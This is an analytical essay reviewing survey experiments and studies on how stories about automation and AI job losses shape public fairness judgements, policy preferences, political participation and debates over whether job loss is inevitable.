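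In the first story, new technology has made the plant obsolete, and its workers need new skills. In the second, managers chose to close a profitable factory and gave the savings to shareholders. In the third, cheap imports have cost an American town 400 jobs.

| Story | Who gains | Remedy it invites | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Customers | Retraining | Managers decided when to close the plant and how much severance to pay |
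| Corporate choice | Shareholders | Higher taxes on profits, larger severance payments, a union veto over new machines | Imports were taking the company's customers |
| Foreign competition | Firms and workers abroad | A tariff on pumps | Robots now do much of the work |

Not all of these remedies would help the 400 workers. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments, sorts remedies into categories including income protection, training, investment and regulation. A tariff is none of these, and here it would mostly help the company, which could sell more pumps from Tennessee. Unemployment benefits would help the workers whichever story was right, but only in the corporate story is there someone who could pay for more generous benefits.

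### A story that blames the rich

Jeffrey (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, told people in Britain about their vulnerability to job losses from automation. As people felt more vulnerable, their support for redistributive policies stayed the same or fell.

Jeffrey also tested political rhetoric close to the corporate story. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Automation and the future of work*, the message was that the rich benefit from automation at workers' expense. People who read about job losses in this form were more likely than a control group, who read nothing about automation, to think the resulting inequality would be unfair. They also became more supportive of several redistributive policies. The effects were strongest among more educated people, whom Jeffrey expected automation to affect increasingly. That expectation looks right now that chatbots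 can write and program.

Jeffrey attributes the change in policy views to the sense of unfairness. This is plausible, but the rhetoric also told readers that the rich are gaining from automation. Readers may support a basic income because they have learned who could pay for it, without feeling any angrier. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a text that describes the job losses as unfair without mentioning who profits.

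The rhetoric also appeared without a counterargument. Amsalem and Zoizner found that frames have only small effects when people see competing ones. If a politician blamed the rich, opponents would soon reply that automation makes goods cheaper.

Support for redistribution can also increase without blame, as it did when Golin and Rauh showed workers figures for their personal risk. But such figures are unlikely to alarm workers who already expect to lose their jobs, while blaming the rich might still persuade them.

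### Whether automation seems unfair by itself

Without such rhetoric, people don't seem to find automation especially unfair. In Ladreit's *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (2022), 2,977 Americans read a short article about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its workers. One version gave no reason for the layoffs. The other, similar to the technology story, explained that machines would take over part of the production. People who learned about the machines were more likely to think the company was justified, but the two groups had the same policy preferences on average.

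In the group that got no explanation, about three-quarters of people already supported retraining and financial help for the workers, so there was limited room for mentioning the machines to increase support. Ladreit also describes an American experiment by Jeffrey and Konstantinos Matakos, in which learning that automation threatens equality had little effect on most people's views on redistribution, but seemed to change the views of people who had recently had a setback in the labour market.

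Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, tested whether people judge automation less harshly when they learn about its benefits. In March 2022 they surveyed about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Everyone read about a manufacturer introducing new technology. A sixth read only about the costs, in a news story that quoted a worker with 20 years at the firm. He said up to 150 people would lose their jobs and the rest would have to accept lower wages. Another sixth read, without any figures, that some jobs would go, others would appear and prices might fall.

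Everyone else saw four tables with figures for jobs, wages and prices that the researchers varied at random. This design, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature of a scenario affects people's judgements. People in all three groups then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the company's decision was fair.

| What people read | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|
| Costs only | 3.23 |
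| Costs and benefits, without numbers | 3.68 |
| Costs and benefits, with numbers | 3.37 |

Even people who read only about the costs were slightly closer to calling the decision fair than unfair. Those who read about benefits without numbers, such as "some jobs will be gained", were the most favourable, probably because they imagined a better outcome than the tables showed. In the average table, the firm halved its 200 low-skilled jobs, cut the pay of those who stayed by a quarter and added 67 high-skilled jobs. At those averages, its wage bill would rise from $26 million to about $39 million, but low-skilled workers' share of it would drop from 23% to 6%.

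Prices affected people's judgements more than any other factor in the tables. The average rating was 3.52 when the product's price halved and 3.19 when it did not change. This may be because everyone buys things, while few people work at the factory. For AI, this suggests that a company could defend layoffs more easily if customers noticed lower bills.

None of this changed what people wanted. Magistro and her colleagues asked about eight policies, from a basic income to restrictions on trade, and found no differences among the groups. Retraining was the most popular in every group.

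The experiment's costs-only story included a worker who called the change devastating, so part of its effect on fairness judgments may come from the worker's account rather than from leaving out the benefits. All participants also read about automation, so the experiment can't show whether the topic itself changes policy views.

Jeffrey and Magistro seem to disagree about whether fairness affects the policies people want because they studied the fairness of different things. Magistro's participants judged one company's decision, and a person can think a company acted reasonably and still want the government to retrain its former workers. The rhetoric in Jeffrey's study was about who gains across the whole economy, which is closer to the question of whom to tax.

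Many people may now hold Jeffrey's view without prompting. In a 2026 King's College London survey, most Britons doubted that AI's economic gains would be shared fairly, according to Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*. *UK public fears AI will mostly benefit investors and large companies*, from Compare the Cloud, reports that 53% supported guaranteed retraining and the same share supported a tax on firms that replace workers with AI. Jeffrey's rhetoric might have less effect on an audience that already agrees with it.

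### Blaming foreigners for what machines do

Many people whose jobs are threatened by automation want limits on immigration and trade. In the 2016 American National Election Studies survey, workers in occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as easier to automate were more likely to want less immigration and to oppose free trade agreements. This held after controlling for education, income, party and other differences, and also within a group that included teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, who face almost no competition from imports. Only three of 3,650 answers to a question about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology.

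Politicians have also given trade far more attention than automation. By April 2020, Donald Trump had mentioned trade or tariffs in at least 528 tweets and automation, robots or technology in 29, according to Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*. They don't think the focus on trade works only because voters are mistaken about why jobs disappear.

In one model, a citizen who learns of layoffs chooses a mix of two remedies. One counteracts the cause, through a tariff or a limit on automation, and the other compensates the workers, for example through unemployment benefits. The more the first remedy reduces workers' losses, the less compensation they need. If a plant's closure would cost its workers $20 million a year in pay and a tariff saved $12 million of that, benefits would have to replace only $8 million.

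The citizen is also, to some degree, an economic nationalist who wants her country to depend less on imports. A tariff appeals to her because it both protects jobs and reduces imports. A limit on automation also protects jobs, but in a country that leads in technology it weakens an industry that makes the country more self-sufficient. She therefore leans towards tariffs when jobs move abroad and towards compensation when her own country's machines replace workers.

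Chaudoin and Mangini tested this on Americans with a news article about layoffs at a car plant, which they wrote in four versions:

| | Source in the United States | Source abroad |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines** | An American firm's technology replaces the workers | A foreign firm's technology replaces the workers |
| **Other workers** | The jobs move to another state | The jobs move to another country |

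As the model predicted, people put more weight on redistribution, relative to counteracting the cause, when American machines replaced the workers than when the jobs moved abroad. That comparison is flawed because counteracting the cause meant limiting automation in the first case and imposing a tariff in the second, and people may prefer tariffs. The other comparisons are more convincing. People put less weight on redistribution when the machines were foreign instead of American, and more when the jobs moved to another state instead of another country.

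An American laid off because of a foreign robot is no worse off than one laid off because of an American robot, so the size of the loss can't explain why people respond differently to the two. Chaudoin and Mangini expect Americans to become more willing to limit automation, including American automation, as China and other countries improve their own technology. If they are right, people who read that a Chinese AI model replaced 300 call-centre workers would want different policies from people who read the same headline about an American model.

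Researchers in Spain found a similar pattern using short accounts of firms that replaced staff with robots or foreign workers. People were more likely to want the government to stop a firm from replacing staff with foreign workers than with robots. Support for redistribution did not differ between the two cases, and compensation was more popular than prevention in both.

In a second Spanish experiment, people chose which of two unemployed workers should receive a payment similar to a basic income. Workers who had lost their jobs to technology seemed no more or less deserving than those who had lost them to offshoring or bad management.

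The Spanish results are more consistent with Chaudoin and Mangini's findings than with their explanation, because Spain is not a leader in automation technology. A simpler explanation is that offshoring visibly benefits the foreigners who get the jobs, while a robot earns no wages and belongs to no rival group.

Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, argues that people target foreigners because they like technology. Surveys over a decade showed that Americans viewed technology favourably despite worrying about jobs. When Wu drew people's attention to job losses caused by technology, Republicans became more likely to want tighter limits on immigration and Democrats more likely to want higher tariffs. Both groups remained reluctant to restrict technology.

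Ladreit's experiment suggests that people sometimes misidentify the cause of layoffs. Among people who read about layoffs with no stated cause, those who said they had once lost a job to robots or foreign competition supported tariffs and immigration limits more than the others did. This difference disappeared among people who were told that machines had caused the layoffs. Perhaps people who have lost jobs this way assume that foreigners are responsible unless told otherwise.

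This result is fragile because it depends on the small group of people who had been displaced. With about 990 people in each of her three groups, Ladreit could reliably detect effects of 0.13 standard deviations. If one person in ten had been displaced, a comparison of displaced people in two of the groups could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4, which would be very large for one article. The result also seems to conflict with Zhang's finding that evidence about automation did not make people less hostile to trade and immigration. But Zhang gave people facts about the whole country, while Ladreit named the cause of one set of layoffs.

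Learning about automation reduced demand for nationalist policies in Ladreit's experiment but increased it in Wu's. These results can both be right, because Ladreit's comparison group had read about layoffs with no stated cause, while Wu's had not read about any layoffs. Suppose 40% of people want tighter limits on immigration when they have read nothing about job losses, 50% after reading about unexplained layoffs, and 45% after reading that robots caused the layoffs. Wu would find that the robot story raised support by 5 points, and Ladreit would find that identifying robots as the cause lowered it by 5. If this explanation is right, accurate reporting can undo part of the misdirected blame, but news of layoffs still increases hostility to foreigners.

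Politicians have had little reason to correct the mistake. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI and automation hardly feature in party platforms or parties' social media posts in Europe or the United States. It also cites *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation* (Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues, 2024), which found that candidates who promise to protect workers gain fewer votes from job losses caused by technology than from offshoring.

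### Four beliefs about who gains from AI

A politician who wants to blame someone for AI job loss has to start from what voters already think. For *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (2026), Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 and analysed the 5,027 complete responses. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT, then predicted separately how adopting this kind of AI would affect a company's profits, the demand for its products, their quality and price, and its workers' skills, wages, inequality and employment.

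The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into types by their pattern of answers. They chose four types because adding more improved the model's fit by less and less.

| Type | Share | Expected effects of AI | Policies | Past vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | Companies profit, workers lose jobs and pay, and customers get worse products at higher prices | Taxing and regulating AI, less immigration | Trump in the US; New Democratic Party in Canada |
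| Complementers | 33.5% | Workers become better at their jobs and products improve, though hiring falls and prices rise | Education and reskilling | Biden in the US; Liberals in Canada |
| Uncertains | 17% | Don't know | No distinctive set | No clear pattern |
| Skeptics | 12% | Little effect on anything | Least support for most policies, but not for cutting immigration | Trump in the US |

The table compares each type's policy preferences and votes with those of the other types, mainly the Complementers. Most people in every type did not hold an unusual view on policy, and regulating AI and reskilling workers were the most popular choices overall. Contrary to the general pattern, Complementers were more likely than Substituters to want restrictions on trade.

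Substituters leaned towards a right-wing candidate in the United States. In Canada, they leaned towards the New Democrats, a left-wing party with ties to unions. People who believe that companies will profit from AI while workers lose can therefore vote for the left or the right, perhaps depending on what the parties offer. The New Democrats can blame employers without offending many supporters because the party has few links to the technology industry. Borwein and colleagues expect that American Republicans, whose leaders have since allied themselves with AI companies, might redirect the same worry towards immigrants.

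The survey can't show that the media created these beliefs, or that the beliefs determine votes. It measured everything at one time and did not track what news people followed. People also reported how they had voted in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so their opinions about it can't have caused those votes. Party loyalty may have shaped their opinions, or a factor such as a university education or living in a city may have shaped both their opinions and their votes.

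In a small experiment within the survey, the researchers told some people, chosen at random, how AI could benefit different kinds of workers, and this barely changed anyone's predictions. One message seems too little to move a person from one type to another, though years of news might.

The shares have probably changed since 2023. Complementers tended to be younger, but young adults have since become more worried about AI. Many of the Uncertains have presumably made up their minds.

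Battiston and colleagues provide better evidence on whether a political message can change the policies people want. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and randomly assigned most of them to read one of three invented political statements. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined both.

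In the control group, which read no statement, 64% thought politicians should intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Readers of the pessimistic statement were also more likely than readers of the optimistic one to choose a robot tax. Readers of the optimistic and balanced statements became more supportive of tax credits for innovation.

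Each story had its own winners, losers and promised remedy, so it's unclear which part caused these effects. Some of the content seems not to have affected support for redistribution, which rose by similar amounts after all three statements, even though one predicted that AI would create jobs and another that it would destroy them. Support may have risen simply because the statements got people to think about the subject.

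## Whether the job-loss story draws people into politics or away from it

People who want a robot tax or higher unemployment benefits have to vote, campaign or sign something to get them. In 2026, two research teams published experiments on whether messages about AI and jobs make people more willing to get involved politically, and their results seem to conflict. In the first, people who read that AI would destroy jobs were less willing to get involved than people who read that it would create them. In the second, good news about jobs reduced people's willingness and bad news did not.

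### Two futures and trust in democracy

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) begins with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. In most of those countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. The survey ran in April and May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release (Tognetti, 2026, *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy*).

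The average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale, which ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* calls "well above the neutral midpoint". With so many respondents, chance can't explain the difference from 3, but 0.16 is small when an answer can be up to 2 points from the midpoint.

People who thought of AI as replacing workers were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology. This held after the researchers controlled for respondents' politics, background and attitudes to technology. The survey can't show which came first, though. Someone who already thinks the government works for big companies has good reason to expect those companies to use AI to cut jobs.

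To test for cause, Granulo and his colleagues ran preregistered experiments on 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Each person read about a future in which AI either eliminated more jobs than it created or created more than it eliminated. In both countries, people who read about net job loss reported greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. The preprint had reported the same two effects in an experiment on 400 Americans.

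The size of these effects is hard to estimate because the paper's abstract gives no figures and ScienceBlog calls the effect "very large" without a number. With about 600 people per group, a difference must be at least about 0.11 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the effects were probably at least that big.

A very large effect would be surprising, given the medium-sized effects on attitudes that Amsalem and Zoizner found. The question participants were asked may partly explain it. If "erosion of trust" meant how much trust democracy would lose in the future they had just read about, many would sensibly answer that mass job loss would do a lot of damage, even if their own trust had not changed.

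The design has a more important limit. The abstract, the University of Vienna's announcement and ScienceBlog all describe two scenarios, and none mentions a neutral group. Without one, nobody can tell which scenario moved people. Suppose that willingness to engage averaged 4.0 out of 7 after the job-replacing text and 4.3 after the job-creating text. What this means depends on a number that the experiment did not collect:

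| Willingness with no text | After job-replacing text | After job-creating text | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.3 | Bad news puts people off |
| 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 | Good news draws people in |
| 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.3 | Both draw people in, good news more so |

Only the first row supports the paper's title as most readers would understand it. In the third row, a journalist who warned of job losses would encourage participation.

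Accounts of the study also tend to report willingness as behaviour. The University of Vienna wrote that people who see AI as destroying jobs participate less in political debates, and ScienceBlog's article opens with an imagined reader who skips local elections. The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, and they were not about voting.

### Three statements and three petitions

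Battiston and colleagues, whose invented political statements changed the policies people wanted, did have a control group. After the policy questions, they asked all respondents whether they would support one of three Change.org petitions or none. The petitions matched the statements, with one calling for promoting AI, one for protecting workers from it, and one for doing both.

In the control group, 45% were willing to sign a petition, with 17% choosing the pessimistic one, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. The table shows each statement's effects on willingness to sign and on demand for intervention, in percentage points.

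| Statement | Politicians should intervene (64% in control group) | Willing to sign a petition (45% in control group) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |

Readers of the balanced statement wanted more government action but were less willing to sign a petition for it. Readers of the pessimistic statement wanted much more government action but were hardly more willing to sign. One possible reason is that every statement came from a politician who promised to deal with the matter, which could make signing seem unnecessary.

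The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is too broad for these results. Two of the three statements reduced the number of willing people by about one in fifteen. The pessimistic statement did not, and its confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1.7 points to a rise of about 3.3, so a 3-point fall is unlikely.

"Politicizing" also overstates what happened in the survey. When parties fight over an issue, voters hear rival politicians attack each other. Each participant here read a statement from one politician with no opponent, and even in the balanced statement, a single moderate gave both sides of the argument. We can learn little from the experiment about what would happen if one party campaigned against AI layoffs and the other defended them.

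The fall in willingness came from people who had no clear opinion beforehand. When asked earlier in the survey to describe how automation and AI were affecting jobs, 29% of respondents gave answers that amounted to "don't know". The statements may have led these people to conclude that the issue was complicated and best left alone. Fewer people probably lack a clear opinion now than in October 2024, when the survey began, so the same statements might put off fewer people today.

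Dropouts also complicate the results. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, and some gave up. The three statement groups were 16% to 20% smaller than the control group, which had no such questions. Those who left tended to be younger, poorer and less educated. Battiston and his colleagues reweighted the data to allow for this, and the results became slightly stronger, but reweighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as impatience.

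The effects on willingness were also about twice as large among people who made few mistakes on those questions. But the control group wasn't asked any questions of this kind, so the comparison is between careful readers and the whole control group.

Comparisons between the statements are safer, because all three groups faced the same hurdle and lost similar numbers of people. Readers of the pessimistic statement were 3.8 points more willing to sign than readers of the optimistic one (margin of error about 2.6 points). If dropouts made willingness look lower than it really was in all three groups, the pessimistic statement would actually have raised it.

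### Who responded to the pessimistic statement

Some people did become more willing to sign after the pessimistic statement. Among those over 65, willingness rose by 6.7 points, and support for the pessimistic petition rose by 7.7. The pattern was similar among people the paper describes as not in employment, education or training. That phrase usually refers to young people, but the group made up a third of the sample, which is far too many unless it included retired people, who made up 24%.

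The warning seems to have mobilised people who had little risk of losing a job to AI. Among those whose occupations were most exposed to AI, it made no difference to overall willingness, although slightly more of them chose the pessimistic petition. Battiston and colleagues looked at about a dozen subgroups, so one or two are likely to show a significant effect by chance. But the rise in support for the pessimistic petition among older people is probably too large to be due to chance.

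This fits the survey's finding that the statements did not make people think their own jobs were in more danger. Older respondents may have been thinking about their children or the country. They also vote at high rates, so politicians have a reason to notice if older voters turn against AI.

### Why the two results differ

The missing control group in the study by Granulo's team doesn't explain why its result conflicts with that of Battiston and his colleagues. Even without their own control group, Battiston and his colleagues would have found that the pessimistic statement made people more willing to act than the optimistic one did. Granulo's team, which compared two scenarios in much the same way, found the reverse.

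The contrast is sharpest in the United States, which both teams studied. Americans who read the pessimistic statement were 7.5 points more willing to sign than those who read the optimistic one. The gap was 2.6 points in Germany and 1.2 in Italy. The differences between countries could be chance, but the American result makes it hard to argue that Europeans and Americans simply react differently.

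The experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Granulo and colleagues | Battiston and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A future in which AI destroys more jobs than it creates, or the reverse | A politician's statement about AI and automation |
| Remedy in the message | None in the published descriptions | Policies to promote AI, protect workers, or both |
| Action | Engaging politically with future AI developments | Signing one of three petitions |
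| Trust in democracy | Lower after the job-replacing text | Measured, but effects not reported |

The most interesting difference between the studies is that only one seems to have offered a remedy. Its pessimistic politician followed the bad news with a promise to protect workers and "foster a fair and just transition", so a reader could come away worried but still believing that the government could do something. Granulo's participants apparently read only about the job losses. Both results make sense if a warning without a remedy makes politics seem useless and a remedy prevents this.

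Neither study tested this explanation, and the result for the balanced statement is evidence against it. That statement promised to protect workers in almost the same words as the pessimistic one, yet it reduced willingness to sign. So promising a remedy is not enough to keep people involved. It may work only when the threat is clear, and the politician may have made the threat less clear by also saying that AI might create jobs and free workers from repetitive tasks.

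People's willingness to act may depend as much on the action they are offered as on the message. Battiston's participants could choose a petition that someone had already written, while Granulo's had to consider getting involved in AI politics in general, which may suggest more effort, such as attending meetings. A demoralised person might choose the petition but refuse the broader involvement.

A direct test would compare three groups of people, who would read either a warning of job losses, the same warning with a remedy, or nothing. Detecting a difference in willingness between 45% and 42% with 80% power would take about 4,300 people per group, or nearly 13,000 in all. Battiston and colleagues surveyed only slightly fewer people, so the test would be expensive but feasible.

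Granulo and his colleagues recommend telling the public that AI's effect on work is not predetermined and that democratic choices can shape it. This may well be good advice, but it is largely untested. The alternative message in their experiments was that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated. None of their messages said both that AI will destroy jobs and that voters can influence how many, though a person can believe both.

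### Saying yes and signing

In the petition experiment, almost 43% of all respondents said they were willing to sign, but only 320 people, about 3%, did. Roughly one in fifteen of those who said yes followed through.

Part of the gap comes from the procedure. Battiston and his colleagues wanted to show the petition link right after the question, but the polling company did not allow it, so the link appeared on the last screen. By then some people had presumably lost interest or wanted only to collect their payment. Signatures on Change.org are also public, and some people may have worried about being identified even though the researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition to prevent that worry.

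The signers were more moderate than the people who had only said yes. About 52% of the signers chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment can't show whether any message changed how many people actually signed. Even with that match, the experiment would have been far too small. If the optimistic statement cut signatures by the same proportion as it cut willingness, the rate would fall from 2.8% to about 2.6%, and detecting that drop would take around 118,000 people per group.

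The paper calculates that signing at this rate across whole populations would produce 6.8 million signatures in the United States, 3.3 million in Germany and 1.8 million in Italy. It assumes that everyone in each country is personally invited to sign at the end of a survey about AI they are paid to complete, whereas organizers of a real petition have to find people to read it.

The changes in policy views also faded. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again in December 2024 and January 2025, the four groups no longer differed in how much intervention they wanted or in their support for any specific policy. With about 750 people per group, the follow-up had roughly an 80% chance of detecting the original 6.7-point effect if it had persisted in full. It could have missed an effect half that size, so it is safer to say the effect shrank than that it disappeared. The paper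 doesn't report whether the drop in willingness to sign lasted.

In the follow-up, about 40% of people said they had read at least one article or blog post about automation or AI, and a quarter said they had looked up a political leader's position. Some also said they had become politically active on the subject or would in future, but this mostly meant talking to family, friends and colleagues.

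### Voting in places that adopted robots

Elections provide evidence about what people did rather than what they said. *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023) compared turnout in American counties between 2000 and 2016. Some counties had industries that were buying many industrial robots, while others faced growing competition from Chinese imports.

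Simply comparing areas with more and fewer robots could mislead, because where unions are weakening, employers might buy more robots and residents might also lose interest in politics. The researchers therefore predicted each area's robot adoption from how quickly the same industries had adopted robots in five European countries. A town that makes cars has high predicted adoption because carmakers in those countries were buying robots, whatever was happening in the town itself. The researchers used a similar method for Chinese imports, based on the imports of other rich countries.

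Robots and Chinese imports reduced household incomes by similar amounts, but they affected voting differently. Turnout in presidential elections fell by about one percentage point for each standard deviation increase in exposure to robots. Over an eight-year period this came to about a million votes, less than 1% of the total in 2016. Chinese imports did not reduce turnout in presidential elections and increased it in House elections. The loss of income therefore can't explain why turnout fell in areas with more robots. In a separate national survey, the fall was concentrated among people whose work was most at risk of automation.

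Chugunova and her colleagues studied the effects of robots, not of news about them, so their work can't show that job-loss stories keep people from voting. It does show that people can respond to automation by withdrawing from politics, as the job-replacing frame might lead us to expect. In their survey experiment, people considered layoffs caused by automation more inevitable than layoffs caused by trade, and thought the federal government was less able to deal with them.

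A person can also withdraw from one kind of politics and take up another. Bad news about their own occupation made workers in Golin and Rauh's study less likely to say they would vote but more likely to say they would join a union. A researcher who asked only about voting would have concluded that the news drove them away from politics.

Politicians may contribute to the withdrawal. Areas exposed to robots received fewer and cheaper campaign advertisements, and those advertisements were more likely to blame unemployment on trade. Turnout fell even when the researchers accounted for campaign intensity, so a lack of advertisements can't fully explain the drop. *When Job Losses Feel Inevitable, Voters Stay Home* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a German research centre's blog, describes a possible loop in which people who expect nothing from the government don't vote, campaigns neglect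 them, and they then have even less reason to vote.

The same article suggests that this difference in turnout could speed up automation. If people who fear foreign competition vote and people who fear machines don't, politicians have more reason to restrict trade. A company that can no longer cut costs by moving production abroad may buy robots instead.

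## Whether calling job loss inevitable helps or hinders preparation

People who think that machines will take their jobs whatever anyone does have little reason to vote about it, and many warnings about AI encourage that belief. A headline such as "AI is coming for your job, and nothing can stop it" combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- Capable AI will arrive.
- It will replace most workers.
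- Nothing can change who gains and who loses.

The arrival of capable AI is now hard to dispute. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could barely program four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Economists disagree about whether AI will replace most workers, which also depends on prices, regulation and what customers accept. Who gains and who loses depends on taxes, benefits, wages and ownership, all of which governments affect.

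Industrial robots have affected employment differently in different countries. In the United States, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points. Germany installed far more robots per worker, yet Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found no fall in total employment there. Factories employed fewer people, but service firms employed more, and many factory workers moved to new tasks with the same employer. Germany's strong exports may explain part of the difference, so labour laws and unions may not explain all of it.

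Someone can therefore be nearly certain about the technology and still reject the headline. Suppose she is 95% sure that capable AI will arrive. If it does, she thinks there is a 40% chance that it would replace most workers, and if that happens, a 5% chance that no law could change who gains. She should put the chance that the whole headline is right at 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.05, or about 2%.

### The case for calling it inevitable

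Technological determinism is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to adapt to it. The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, defend a sweeping version in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water. Their evidence is that inventors working separately often reach the same result at the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult both discovered the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The founders expect any country that refuses AI to fall far behind the rest, and they think full automation is desirable because it could bring medical cures and great wealth.

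In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that societies often leave useful technologies unused. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before either could compete with coal, and so changed which technology won. These examples show that people can affect the order and timing of inventions, which Barnett and colleagues partly concede when they write that delay or regulation may be possible. The examples don't show that a country could permanently give up a technology as valuable as full automation.

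People may be able to prepare for job loss while still believing it is inevitable. A ten-year delay would be enough time to rebuild unemployment insurance. Simultaneous invention also doesn't show who will benefit from a technology. From 1912, for example, the Post Office, a government department, ran almost all of Britain's telephones, while a private company dominated the American market. Even a self-described technological determinist, writing in *Water Above the Ocean*, objects that the Mechanize essay offers no evidence that a highly automated world would turn out well by default.

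A more practical argument for calling job loss inevitable is that people plan for what they think is certain. Pension reform supports this only in part. In 1983 the US Congress raised the retirement age for a full pension from 65 to 67, phased in over decades, because the population was clearly ageing. But Congress acted only when the pension fund was months from running short, so certainty about the distant future had not been enough. Reform also made sense only because people thought poverty in old age could be prevented.

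Governments don't need to be certain of mass job loss to prepare for it, just as people insure their houses against fire even though most never have one. Suppose a state could modernise the computers that pay unemployment benefits for $200 million, and that doing so would prevent $2 billion of harm from late payments in a wave of mass layoffs. The project is worthwhile if the chance of such a wave is above 10%. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* similarly argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. In July 2026 more than 200 economists warned that countries cannot improvise their institutions in the middle of the transformation, according to Human Resources Director's *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* (2026). That is a reason to start early even if the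 transformation turns out to be smaller than feared.

Amodei argues that warnings give people more time to prepare. "The first step is warn," he said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), and he thought workers would be a little better off even if a warning was all they got. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If Congress needs five years to pass a law, the warning has to come five years before the law is needed.

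Early warnings of job loss can make later ones less credible. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so this doesn't refute it. But people who heard in 2025 that mass unemployment could be a year away may take the next warning less seriously. An early warning also helps only people who think they can use the extra time, and those who hear that job loss is inevitable may see no point in preparing.

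Forecasters shouldn't soften a true forecast to keep people's spirits up, but honesty is also a reason to give probabilities rather than call job loss inevitable. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the leading debates about AI's future are largely philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, which evidence alone can't yet settle. Given that uncertainty, a forecaster can honestly call mass job loss likely if governments and companies carry on as they are. Bailey and Mansouri (2025), two academics who oppose an unregulated roll-out of AI, describe it as the most likely outcome but not an inevitable one.

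Amodei doesn't think the outcome of AI development is fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but rejects the idea that building AI carries fixed odds of disaster. He wants companies to slow down enough to develop it safely. That essay is mainly about accidents and misuse, but he takes a similar view of jobs. In another essay, quoted by Fortune (2026), he writes that the market will "inevitably" produce both cost-cutting and new business, and that steering companies towards new business could buy time.

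### The case against

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) groups policies for workers into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Someone who thinks companies will automate regardless will see no use for brakes or steers, and may support buffers at most.

Slowing AI down is still an option in late 2026. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if needed. This may not happen, since *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic. But the employees work at the companies building the technology, and they probably wouldn't have asked for tools they thought couldn't work.

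Rougeot answers the title question of *Will AI take everyone's job?* with "Only if we hire it to do so". Each employer has less choice than this answer suggests, because an insurer that keeps its clerks may lose customers to a cheaper rival that replaces them. A tax or rule that applies to every insurer removes that pressure, at least within one country, so the competition that makes automation look inevitable to a single manager is a reason for legislation.

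Inevitability claims may also lower political efficacy, the belief that citizens can influence politics and that government can respond. Bailey and Mansouri describe a widespread sense that AI will happen to us whether we like it or not. They point to people who acted anyway, including the Hollywood screenwriters whose 2023 strike won limits on studios' use of AI to write scripts. The writers had a strong union, and the studios couldn't easily do without their work. Most office workers have neither advantage, so the strike shows that bargaining over AI is possible but not that it would work for a bank clerk.

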